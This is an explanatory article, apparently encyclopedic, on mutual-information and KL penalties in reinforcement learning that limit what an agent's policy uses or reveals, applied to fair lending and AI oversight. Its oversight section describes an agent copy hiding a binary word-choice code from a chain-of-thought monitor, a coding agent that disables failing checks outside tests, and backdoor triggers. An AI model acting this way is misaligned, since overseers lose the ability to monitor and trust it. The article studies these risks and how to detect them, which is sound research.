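# Information-theoretic penalties that limit what an agent's policy uses or reveals

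## Background: policies, information and the oversight problem

An information-theoretic penalty is a term in an agent's training objective that subtracts reward for each bit of information the agent's actions take from a chosen input or reveal to an observer. The idea combines reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used such a penalty to train an agent that hides its goal from a rival. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) used one to train agents whose visible actions do not reveal sensitive facts. Such penalties might also help with the oversight of AI systems, where the people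 responsible for a system want it to decide on acceptable grounds and want to be able to tell whether it does.

### Policies, rewards and penalties

A policy is a rule π(a|x) that gives the probability of each action a for each input x. In current systems, the rule is usually a neural network. For an agent that plays arcade games, the input is the recent screen images and the action is a joystick move. For a chatbot, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats the prompt as the input and the whole response as the action.

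Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy in small steps. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters to make actions that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward, which is the average reward over the inputs the agent receives and the actions it samples.

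A penalty changes what the algorithm climbs towards:

objective = expected reward − λ × (the quantity to keep small)

The number λ sets how much reward the objective subtracts per unit of the quantity. Suppose one lending policy earns an average reward of 1.00 and uses half a bit of information about the applicant's nationality per decision, while another earns 0.95 and uses none. If λ is 0.05 per bit, the policy that uses nationality scores 0.975 and is still preferred. If λ is above 0.10, it scores lower than the other policy. The penalty therefore doesn't prohibit using nationality, and how much the trained policy uses it depends on how much reward it brings in.

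Developers of chatbots already train with a penalty of this general form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, they penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this penalty helps to stabilise training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. But the reference policy receives the same prompt as the policy in training, so if the reference policy already treats applicants differently by nationality, the new policy can do the same without penalty. Penalising the use of nationality requires comparing the new policy with a default policy that does not receive nationality as an input.

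A policy's use of information is also harder to penalise than most other things it does. A grader can score a single loan decision by itself, but can't tell from one approval how far it depended on nationality without comparing it with what the policy would have done in other cases. Cundy and Ermon similarly note that their own penalty, unlike the reward, depends on the whole distribution of behaviour that the policy produces, which makes it harder to optimise.

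### Measuring information with coins

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable A that takes the value a with probability p(a), it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three flips have 3 bits. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) equates the information in a flip with the uncertainty that the flip removes, so a coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Papers that use natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

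Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(A;U) = H(A) − H(A|U)

Here H(A|U) is the average entropy left in A once U is known. Let U be the flip of a fair coin and A a clerk's report of the result, which is correct nine times in ten. The report is equally likely to be heads or tails, so H(A) is 1 bit. Once U is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the report remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so learning the report also reduces uncertainty about the flip by 0.53 bits on average. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

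Conditional mutual information measures how much U still tells about A once a third variable X is known:

I(A;U|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,U)

Conditioning on a third variable can increase or decrease the mutual information between two others. Suppose U and X are independent fair coin flips, and a lamp A lights up when they match. The lamp is on half the time whichever way U lands, so I(A;U) is zero. But for someone who knows X, U determines whether the lamp is on, so I(A;U|X) is 1 bit. Now suppose the two coins always land the same way, and the lamp lights up when X is heads. Then I(A;U) is 1 bit, but I(A;U|X) is zero, because someone who knows X learns nothing more from U.

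The remaining measure, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/Q(a)]

The KL divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same. It is 0.53 bits when P is the nine-in-ten coin and Q is the fair coin, but 0.74 bits when the coins are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The clerk's report also carried 0.53 bits because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of A for a known U and the overall distribution of A. For the clerk, those two distributions are the nine-in-ten coin and the fair one. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) sets out this identity, which matters in practice because it expresses mutual information as a gap between two policies that a program can compute at each step.

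Much of these measures' appeal for oversight comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of A can add information about U. If someone produces Z from A with no other access to U, then I(Z;U) ≤ I(A;U). When a second, equally careless clerk copies out the first clerk's report, the copy matches the coin 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits of information about it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that randomised processing is no better than deterministic processing at creating information.

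Cundy and Ermon use the theorem to get a worst-case guarantee. Even an adversary who knows the policy's parameters and how the environment works, and who has unlimited computing power, gains at most I(A;U) bits on average from seeing the action. This guarantee depends on the proviso about "no other access". In the example of the lamp that lights when two coins match, an observer who sees only the lamp learns nothing about U, but one who also sees X can work it out exactly. A bound on leakage therefore applies only to an observer with a particular view. The bound can also be too pessimistic because, as Strouse and colleagues note, a real observer may lack the computing power to decode the available information. The information that a limited decoder can extract is called usable information.

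### Using an input and revealing it

A penalty on information can serve two different purposes, and the formulas look alike enough that it is easy to mix them up.

One purpose of these penalties is to limit what the policy uses. A policy uses a restricted input U if changing U, with the permitted inputs X held fixed, changes the probabilities of the actions A. The natural measure of this is I(A;U|X), which involves no observer. For a lender, the test is to compare the chances of approval for two files that match in income, debts and credit history but differ in nationality. A penalty on I(A;U|X) is called a use penalty.

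The other purpose is to limit what the action A reveals about a protected variable U. A penalty for this purpose is a leakage penalty, and its form depends on what the observer sees. In Cundy and Ermon's basic case, an adversary sees one action and none of the agent's inputs, so the measure is I(A;U), with the other inputs averaged over rather than held fixed. Strouse and colleagues describe an agent, Alice, who knows the goal G of a game, and a second agent, Bob, who must guess it by watching her. If Bob sees both her situation S and her actions, I(A;G|S) measures what he can learn about the goal from an action. If he sees only the situations she gets into, the measure is I(S;G). Strouse and colleagues also show that this information can be either penalized, so that the agent learns to hide its goal, or rewarded, so that it learns to signal it.

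Bob's I(A;G|S) has the same form as the measure of use. A use penalty holds the other inputs fixed because the developer allows the policy to rely on them, while Bob's measure holds them fixed because he can see them.

The two lamps show how much use and leakage can differ. The lamp that lights when the coins match uses the full 1 bit of U but reveals nothing about U to a person who sees only the lamp. The lamp wired to the glued coins uses nothing from U beyond what X supplies, yet it reveals U completely. A developer who penalized leakage in the first case, or use in the second, would measure zero and conclude that nothing was wrong.

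### Three oversight goals

The oldest of the three worries is about forbidden features, which are inputs, or facts inferable from inputs, that overseers do not want decisions to depend on. For example, a model that approves or refuses mortgages must ignore nationality. In the United Kingdom, the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* count nationality as part of the protected characteristic of race. Whether "ignore" should mean zero use or zero leakage is partly a legal question. A complaint that the lender treated two matching files differently corresponds roughly to I(A;U|X). A complaint that approvals fall unevenly across groups is closer to I(A;U). Cundy and Ermon show that, for one-off decisions, bringing their measure to zero amounts to demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of group.

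American credit rules used to allow complaints that a lending practice had unequal results for different groups, including groups defined by national origin. Under this "effects test", a lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could meet. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now removed the test, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary of the new rule by the law firm Cooley.

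Hidden messages are a newer concern. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and a monitor (a person or another model) can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose an agent that manages a company's payments passes its reasoning to a second copy of itself, and the two copies share a code in which "so" stands for 0 and "therefore" for 1. Twenty such choices, scattered through a paragraph about invoices, would be enough to identify one account among a million. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography. Here the protected variable is the message, the action is the text, and the relevant observer is a monitor without the code.

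The UK AI Security Institute lists the problem in its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*. The institute considers it unclear whether a network could learn cryptographically strong steganography, which usually needs deeper computation than a language model performs internally. But it cites 2025 work by Skaf and colleagues and by Karpov and colleagues as showing that models can spontaneously develop weaker ciphers.

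The last case is a model that behaves well only during tests. A coding agent might repair faults properly when its working folder looks like a benchmark, but quietly disable the failing checks when the folder seems to belong to a paying customer. The folder's name is a situational cue, a feature of the input that indicates whether the model is in testing, training or deployment. Here U is the cue, A is the choice between an honest repair and a shortcut, and the programming task is held fixed, which makes this a problem of use. AISI discusses a similar problem, the backdoor, where a trigger in the input switches a system to different behaviour, and warns that it may be impossible to detect before the trigger appears.

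### Simpler remedies

Deleting the nationality field may not stop a policy from using nationality. Cundy and Ermon note that other inputs may be correlated with a deleted one, as a zip code is with race. Such a permitted input is called a proxy, and names can also be proxies. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants for mortgage lending, researchers planted a wire transfer in a bank statement and varied the sender's name. Averaged over seven models, the rate of classing the transfer as foreign was 58.3 percentage points higher for non-English personal names than for English ones. GPT-5.5 classed the transfer as foreign for 70% of the names in Arabic script, but for none of the English names or the Arabic names in Latin letters. The experiment shows that models readily infer a missing field from other inputs, but it does not show that anyone would lose a loan, because the names were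 those of people sending money, not of applicants.

Deletion can also remove useful information. Cundy and Ermon imagine a scheduling agent that knows about employees' medical conditions and buys equipment that lets everyone work any shift, so the rota need not reflect anyone's health. An agent that couldn't see the conditions would have no reason to buy the equipment. For situational cues, there may be no field to delete, since a folder name, a date or an oddly tidy request could each reveal a test.

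The other obvious remedy, punishing bad outputs, works only if someone recognises them. A steganographic paragraph looks like any other, and a model that behaves well in every test produces nothing there to punish. A biased loan decision can also be hard to spot on its own. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) took 2,500 loan applications and changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt ratio an insurmountable concern in one and acceptable in the other.

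A model may hold information internally that comparisons of its outputs don't detect. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of white Americans. They found no difference in approvals, so a penalty on what those decisions revealed about race would have been close to zero. Yet the network's internal activations separated the two groups more and more strongly from layer to layer. When the researchers added the average difference between the groups back into the middle layers, they reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction. This artificial intervention is evidence of what the stored signal could do, not of what it does in ordinary use. The researchers could also make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters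 in a single layer.

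## Charging a policy for the inputs it uses

Under a use penalty, the training algorithm maximises

E[reward] − λ·I(A;G|S)

where G is the restricted input and S the permitted ones, written U and X above. Papers on the subject write G because their restricted input is usually a goal, such as the position of the exit in a maze. For the lender, G would be the applicant's nationality and S the rest of the file.

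To turn this into a cost for each decision, the training program compares the policy with one that can't see G.

### Departures from a default policy

Let π(a|s,g) be the policy. Averaging it over the goals that remain possible in state s gives the default policy:

π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g)

This is how the agent acts on average, from the point of view of someone who knows the state but not the goal. Mutual information is an average KL divergence, as it was for the clerk and the coin, so

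I(A;G|S) = E[KL(π(·|S,G) ‖ π₀(·|S))]

The penalty is zero in states where the agent does the same thing whatever the goal. Suppose a T-shaped maze has its exit at one end of the crossbar, equally likely to be left or right. The agent incurs no penalty while walking up the stem. At the junction, an agent that always turns the correct way incurs a penalty of one bit. After the turn, its position shows which side the exit is on, so the default policy continues in the same direction and there is no further penalty.

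Computing π₀ exactly is often impractical, because there may be too many goals to average over, or the developer may not know how likely each one is. Any other policy q(a|s) that can't see the goal can take its place. Splitting log(π/q) into log(π/π₀) + log(π₀/q) and averaging gives

E[KL(π‖q)] = I(A;G|S) + E[KL(π₀‖q)]

The last term is never negative, so a wrong default policy can only make the penalty too large. Suppose an agent has two actions and two equally likely contexts, with a different right action in each, and it picks the right one 88% of the time. Its true default policy picks each action half the time, and the agent uses 0.47 bits of information about the context. If the developer instead uses a default that picks the first action 70% of the time, the penalty rises to 0.60 bits.

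The charge can overstate how much the policy uses G, which is safer for oversight than understating it. A charge of zero proves that the policy made no use of G on the inputs where training measured it. Estimates that rely on a discriminator, a model that tries to guess G from the action, tend to understate the use, since a low estimate may only mean that the discriminator is weak.

### InfoBot

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam et al., 2019) applied this bound to agents that navigate mazes. Its policy network has an encoder that takes the state and the goal and produces a random code Z, and a decoder that takes the state and Z, but not the goal, and picks the action. Information about the goal can reach the action only through Z, so the data processing inequality gives I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S), and penalizing the information Z carries about the goal also limits how much the action can carry.

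The charge on the code needs a goal-blind distribution to compare it with. Goyal and colleagues used a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, in every state. If the encoder's output is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the charge for each number in the code is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

An encoder that outputs standard normal noise regardless of the goal has zero penalty. One that outputs noise with a mean of +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and a standard deviation of 1, has a penalty of half a nat, or 0.72 bits. Its output carries only 0.49 bits about the direction. The penalty is 0.23 bits higher because it is measured against a fixed default distribution.

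Each training update then does two things. It adjusts the encoder to put less goal information into the code in the present state. It also counts the charge as lost reward, which steers the agent away from routes where it will need the goal later. (The paper's formula for the modified reward has a plus sign in front of the charge, where the objective calls for a minus.)

Goyal and colleagues wanted agents whose habits carry over to new mazes, and they tested for that. In one task, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to reach an object in a randomly chosen outer room, seeing only a small patch of its surroundings. They trained agents on small rooms and tested them on larger ones:

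| Agent | Medium rooms | Large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |
| Same network, no charge (price of zero) | 44% | 24% |
| Standard agent that sees the goal | 56% | 36% |

In the middle row, InfoBot's architecture without the charge did worse than the standard agent, so the improvement comes from the charge. The agents trained with the charge had learned habits that work for many goals, such as heading straight from doorway to doorway. In a second test, agents trained in 6×6 mazes had to solve 11×11 ones. InfoBot reached the goal 64% of the time, while the best rival, an agent with a curiosity bonus, reached it 47% of the time.

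These numbers somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Goyal and colleagues tried five penalty weights in each grid environment and reported the best result. They are success rates, so they don't measure how many bits of goal information the agents still used. They do show that a penalty on using one input can change behaviour well beyond the training mazes, and that it need not make an agent worse at its task.

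The researchers also used the penalty to identify what they call decision states, where the goal matters and the policy departs sharply from the default. They froze a trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting these states. With three rooms to cross, the agent succeeded slightly less often than agents given simpler exploration bonuses (90% against 95%). With five rooms, it succeeded 85% of the time, against 54% with a curiosity bonus and 0% with a bonus based on counting visits. An overseer could use the same method to find where a policy relies on a restricted input.

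### Choosing what the default policy can't see

*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) works with actions directly instead of a code. The default policy is a second neural network, and the developer decides which inputs to hide from it. Training alternates between the two networks. The default learns by imitation to predict the agent's actions from the inputs it can see. The agent learns to earn reward but is penalized for departing from the default.

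For a simulated walking body, the default policy might see the joints but not the target. Walking looks much the same wherever the target is, so the default learns to walk, and the penalty applies only to steering. The best possible default is the agent's average behaviour over all histories that look identical without the hidden inputs. A learned default falls short of that average, so the penalty is too large, by the bound above.

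The choice of which inputs to hide from the default policy therefore determines what the penalty limits. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that if the default saw everything the agent's policy sees, the best default would be a copy of that policy, and the penalty would be zero however the agent behaved.

At the other extreme, the developer can hide the entire state. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, charge for I(S;A), all the information that actions take from the state. The default policy p(a) is then just the frequency with which the agent takes each action. They show that for a given default the best policy is

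π(a|s) = p(a)·exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b p(b)·exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, minus any later charges. (They write β for 1/λ.) The agent starts from its habits and tilts them towards better actions. A low price makes the tilt steep, and a high one leaves the habits almost as they were. When only a goal is hidden, the same formula holds with π₀(a|s) in place of p(a).

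The policy depends on the default, and the default is the average of the policy, so Leibfried and Grau-Moya solve for both by alternating between computing the best policy for the current default and updating the default to the new policy's average. They prove that after M rounds the shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The proof applies when the frequency of each state and the value of the states that follow are fixed. In a full sequential task, the policy affects how often the agent meets each state, and for that case they have evidence from small grid worlds but no general proof.

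### Older roots

Leibfried and Grau-Moya trace the penalty to a 2011 chapter by Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani, who let the default adapt to the policy in small decision problems solvable with tables. In economics, Christopher Sims had already proposed a closely related theory, rational inattention, in 2003. It holds that people ignore available facts because attending to them takes effort, and Sims measured attention by mutual information. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the resulting choice probabilities, which have the same form as the formula above. Economists still use the theory to interpret data. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), λ is the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information, and the aim is to infer λ from people's choices.

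The same mathematics applies to AI training, but the economic explanation for the penalty does not. In economics, attention takes effort, so a person limits it for her own benefit. A neural network receives every input regardless, and the penalty exists only because the developer adds it to the training objective. The penalty also doesn't have to be measured by mutual information, which most economic applications simply assume, according to *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025).

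### A price is not a ban

The smallest interesting case has two equally likely contexts and two actions. The agent earns 1 for the action that matches the context and 0 for the other. By symmetry the default is a fair coin, so the formula gives the probability of matching as

e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ))

with λ as the price per nat.

| Price λ | Chance of matching | Bits used |
|---|---|---|
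| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.0018 |

In the earlier choice between two lending policies, the one that ignored nationality won at any penalty rate above 0.10 per bit, but only because there were no other policies to choose from. Here, at a penalty rate of 1, an agent that always matches the context scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and one that ignores it scores 0.50. An agent that matches 73% of the time beats both, with 0.62. Training can settle anywhere between full use of the context and none, and in this problem the best policy always uses it at least a little.

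To see why, start from an agent that ignores the context and let it match with probability ½ + ε. The expected reward rises by ε. The information used is about 2ε² nats, so the net gain is

ε − 2λε²

For small enough ε, the gain in reward always exceeds the penalty. At ε = 0.01 and λ = 10, the agent gains 0.01 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.002. The best ε is roughly 1/(4λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

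If a match earns R instead of 1, the chance of matching is 1/(1 + e^(−R/λ)), so doubling the reward has the same effect on behaviour as halving the penalty weight λ. Suppose a lender set λ while its model was handling small loans, then continued training with the same λ on large ones. If nationality predicted repayment equally well in both cases, the model would use it more for the large loans.

In some problems, however, the agent stops using the restricted input at a finite penalty weight. Suppose one context comes up nine times in ten. The best policy that ignores the context always takes the action suited to the common one, and earns an average reward of 0.90. Because this default never takes the other action, the penalty for rare departures from it grows in proportion to their frequency, rather than to the square of their frequency. Above a weight of about 0.46 per nat, the penalty for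 any departure exceeds the gain, so the best policy ignores the context entirely. The result for the even case is therefore limited to problems where the agent already takes both actions and a slight dependence on the restricted input raises its reward, which seems to describe a lender that approves some applicants and refuses others.

The uneven case also shows how the use penalty differs from the entropy bonus, a common training term that rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. The use penalty lets an agent be perfectly predictable as long as it acts the same way in every context. Galashov and colleagues show that the use penalty becomes an entropy bonus when the default is fixed and uniform. With even contexts, the two give the same policy because the true default is uniform. With nine-to-one contexts and a penalty weight of 1, the agent trained with the entropy bonus matches the context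 73% of the time in both contexts, gets an average reward of 0.73 and still uses 0.06 bits. The agent trained with the use penalty always takes the common action, gets an average reward of 0.90 and uses no bits.

### Budgets instead of prices

A developer who wants a definite limit can set a budget C and maximise reward subject to I(A;G|S) ≤ C, where C = 0 bans any use of G. In the two-context problem, a budget of 0.16 bits gives the same policy as a penalty weight of 1. If matching then becomes twice as valuable, the policy's use of G rises to 0.47 bits under the fixed weight but stays at 0.16 bits under the fixed budget.

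Training algorithms usually enforce a limit on information use by adjusting the penalty weight, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below it. In the even two-context problem, no finite weight reduces use to zero, so this method can only approach a ban. A physical limit, such as a channel's capacity, can't be exceeded however large the reward. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) studies a decision-maker who sees each agent's context and must send instructions through a channel of limited capacity. With K actions to choose from, log₂ K bits per agent are always enough to send any instruction. With no channel, the agents can't learn, and their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

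Even when a budget holds exactly, it limits only average use. An agent averages 0.01 bits per decision whether it uses one bit of the restricted input in one decision out of a hundred or 0.01 bits in every decision. InfoBot's agents learned to concentrate their use at junctions because the input helps most there. An agent could likewise ignore a forbidden feature in easy applications but let it decide borderline ones.

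Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *Robust Predictable Control* that a policy which uses at most C nats per episode earns at most R_max·√(C/2) more than the corresponding policy that ignores its inputs, where R_max is the highest reward any episode can yield. With a penalty weight of 1, the two-context agent uses 0.11 nats, so the bound is 0.24, and the agent gains 0.23 over guessing. Because the bound grows with the square root of C, a hundredth of the bits can still bring a tenth of the benefit, so tiny amounts of information are not necessarily harmless.

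### Agents that arrange to need less

Eysenbach and colleagues penalize the information that an agent takes from its whole stream of observations. Their agent encodes each observation and also predicts the next code. The penalty applies only to the information in each code that the agent had not predicted. The developer sets a limit in bits, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of the penalty to meet it.

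The agent can lower the penalty by extracting less information from each observation and by seeking out situations where there is less to observe. On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method scored 3,562 points. A version with a recurrent network, which has memory but makes no explicit prediction of this kind, scored 1,978, and simpler bottlenecks that treat each observation separately scored about 530.

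The driving tests show the second way of saving bits more clearly. The agent earned reward for driving fast without hitting other cars. Agents on tight bit budgets overtook less often, because passing a car requires precise information about where the others are. On a single-lane road they stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation whenever another car came within 15 metres, so keeping back reduced the number of bits it used.

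These agents became cautious without being rewarded for it, which is a welcome side effect. When the penalty applies to a restricted input, the side effects could be good or bad. Cundy and Ermon's scheduling agent buys equipment so that nobody's health affects the rota, and most people would approve of removing the need for the information that way. A lending agent with some control over its caseload might avoid the files where nationality would be most useful to it. Its measured use of nationality would fall, but some applicants would wait longer for a decision. An overseer would therefore have to check which cases the agent handles as well as how it decides them.

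Compressed policies also coped better with missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery floors, but they often received less reward on the tasks they trained for. Eysenbach and colleagues consider this reduction probably unavoidable. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the useful range of penalty weights can be narrow. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and raised the weight gradually, because a high weight at the start stops the agent from learning anything. Performance on unfamiliar poles and carts improved as the weight rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then dropped sharply at higher weights.

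Wu and Sims (2026, *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*) penalized agents for all the state information they used in two small grid worlds where the hazards changed every 100 episodes. (This Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist.) Agents with a higher penalty rate lost less reward after each change but ended up with lower rewards. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) adds a reward bonus for actions that a model can predict from the previous action and the neighbouring states, which favours regular, cyclical movement.

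The same quantity can also show that a policy is ignoring an input it should use. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) concerns robots that receive camera images and a written instruction. When the training data are biased so that the scene nearly determines the action, the mutual information between action and instruction, given the image, is close to zero. Training then does little to make the robot follow the instruction.

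### Successors in language models

The closest match in language models comes from work with a different purpose. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, give a model hints during training, such as the list of tool calls with which a stronger model solved the same task. One network plays two roles, a teacher that sees the hint and a student that doesn't. The teacher's objective is

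E[reward] − β·KL(teacher with hint ‖ student without hint)

which is a use penalty with the hint as G and the student as the default policy. On benchmarks for customer service and travel planning, the method beat the standard recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe included the stronger model's full reasoning.

Penaloza and colleagues want the student to learn to act as if it had seen the hint. The gap between the policy and the default closes partly because the default learns to match the policy. An overseer would instead want the gap to close because the policy stops using the restricted information. The penalty falls in both cases, so a developer who uses a learned default should monitor what the default has learned.

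A better-informed teacher can also lead a student to make confident predictions without the information that would support them. *DAPD* (2026) found this problem in a related method where the teacher sees the reference answer, so some of what the teacher does depends on facts the student can't recover from its prompt. Giving both sides of the comparison the same information reduced the problem.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) applies the formula to messages between models. The sender's penalty is λ times the mutual information between its message and the receiver's identity, given the context, so it tailors a message to the receiver only when a generic one would do noticeably worse.

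Several methods for training models to reason use the information bottleneck, a 1999 idea from Tishby and others that compresses an input while keeping what helps to predict a target. In *IIB-LPO* (2026), the ideal objective penalizes information that the reasoning retains from the prompt and rewards information about the answer. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) uses a conditional version, which counts only the information that the reasoning adds to the prompt. These objectives are hard to compute, so the training code uses substitutes. The substitute in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) requires changing one line of code, and multiplies the model's uncertainty about each token by how much better than expected the response turned out. This takes little computation, but it never compares the model's behaviour with and without a particular input, so it can't limit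 how much the model uses that input.

Consistency training does make that comparison, by teaching a model to respond the same way with and without some irrelevant cue in the prompt. The model's behaviour without the cue serves as the default policy. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to leading questions and to text that disguises harmful requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher sees the plain request and a student sees the disguised one. Basic consistency training has no task reward to weigh against the penalty for departing from the default, so the penalty's weight is effectively infinite.

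Even so, the training doesn't eliminate a model's use of a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four versions of consistency training. The cue was a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", always placed before the question. All four versions made the models follow wrong hints less. On Gemma, two versions removed at least three quarters of the hints' effect, and the other two removed about half.

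Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the objectives, since a model can minimise every one of them by ignoring the hint. An objective with a use penalty also has a reward term, which could in principle preserve the helpful influence, but only if the model could tell good hints from bad ones, because the penalty applies equally to both.

The other result is more worrying for oversight because the objectives don't require it. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. They also tested a few of the trained models' attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) that were already known to carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints caused,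 while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the hint's effect where it applied the penalty but left the pathway from hint to answer in place.

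## Limiting what actions reveal

The right measure for a leakage penalty depends on what the observer can see. Suppose a travel assistant works for an executive who is secretly negotiating to buy a company, G, in either Lyon or Turin. A colleague who can read both her diary and her bookings sees the assistant's situation S and its actions A, so the measure is I(A;G|S). A rival who sees only which airports she visits observes S, so the measure is I(S;G). For a booking website that sees only the actions, it is I(A;G).

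### Hiding a goal from a rival

Strouse and colleagues wanted to prepare Alice for her game against Bob, who has to guess her goal. They had no model of him and did not let her practise against him. They trained her alone and changed her reward at each step to

r̃ₜ = rₜ − λ·KL(π(·|sₜ,g) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ))

Here π₀ is again the goal-blind default policy. If λ is negative, the charge becomes a bonus for making the goal obvious, and the rest of the method stays the same. (They write β for −λ.)

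An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, but this charge also changes whenever the policy does. As in InfoBot, the update therefore needs two terms:

Âₜ·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,g) − λ·∇KL(π(·|sₜ,g) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ))

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The KL term makes Alice act more alike under different goals in her current state. In the other term, Âₜ is how much her modified rewards from this step onwards exceed what was expected. That term makes an action more probable if it led to reward, or to states where she can hide her goal while giving up little reward. Only this term can teach her to take a detour.

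Strouse and colleagues weight the goals in π₀ by their probabilities at the start of the episode, rather than their probabilities given the state Alice has reached. As with any default policy that ignores the goal, the resulting penalty can overestimate the information Alice's actions reveal but never underestimate it. This is safe when the aim is to hide her goal, but when the sign is reversed to encourage sharing, it can reward Alice for signals that give Bob no new information.

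The method was tested on a 5×5 grid with the goal in the top left or top right corner. Alice gained 1 point for reaching the correct corner and lost 1 point for reaching the wrong one. When trained to hide her goal, she walked straight up and turned only when going further up would have lengthened her route. When trained to signal it, she moved sideways at once. Both routes are equally short, so hiding the goal did not make her route longer.

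The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained a Bob who watched her moves. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she signalled it. Alices trained with no information term gave results in between but closer to the signalling ones, so most of the difference comes from hiding rather than from signalling. The results are for the best of ten Bobs trained against each Alice, which makes the test harder for her.

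In a second game, each player needed a key to open the goal door. Bob had the shorter path, so he would win if Alice revealed the goal early. Most keys fitted only one door, but Alice could hide her goal by taking a longer route to a master key that fitted both. Without a penalty she never did this, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every game. With the penalty she took the longer route from about half of the starting positions, and Bob beat or tied her in much less than half of the games. Alice had trained alone, and had learned to give up reward in training for an advantage that appeared only when she faced an opponent.

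For an observer who can't see actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, Strouse and colleagues charge for

log [p(s|g)/p(s)]

which measures how much more often Alice visits a state under the present goal than on average. The training program has to count her visits to every state, which is easy on a grid but impossible with camera images, where they suggest estimating the frequencies with another model. The update also has to adjust her behaviour under the other goals, because a state stops being a clue if she visits it just as often for other reasons. On the grid, penalizing states produced much the same routes as penalizing actions, since her moves determine her positions.

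### An observer who sees only actions

Cundy and Ermon consider a sensitive variable uₜ that can change during an episode and can affect what happens next, whereas Alice's goal affects only her rewards. They maximise total reward subject to I(aₜ;uₜ) ≤ εₜ at every step t, which leads to the Lagrangian

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: E[Σ rₜ] − Σ λₜ·(I(aₜ;uₜ) − εₜ)

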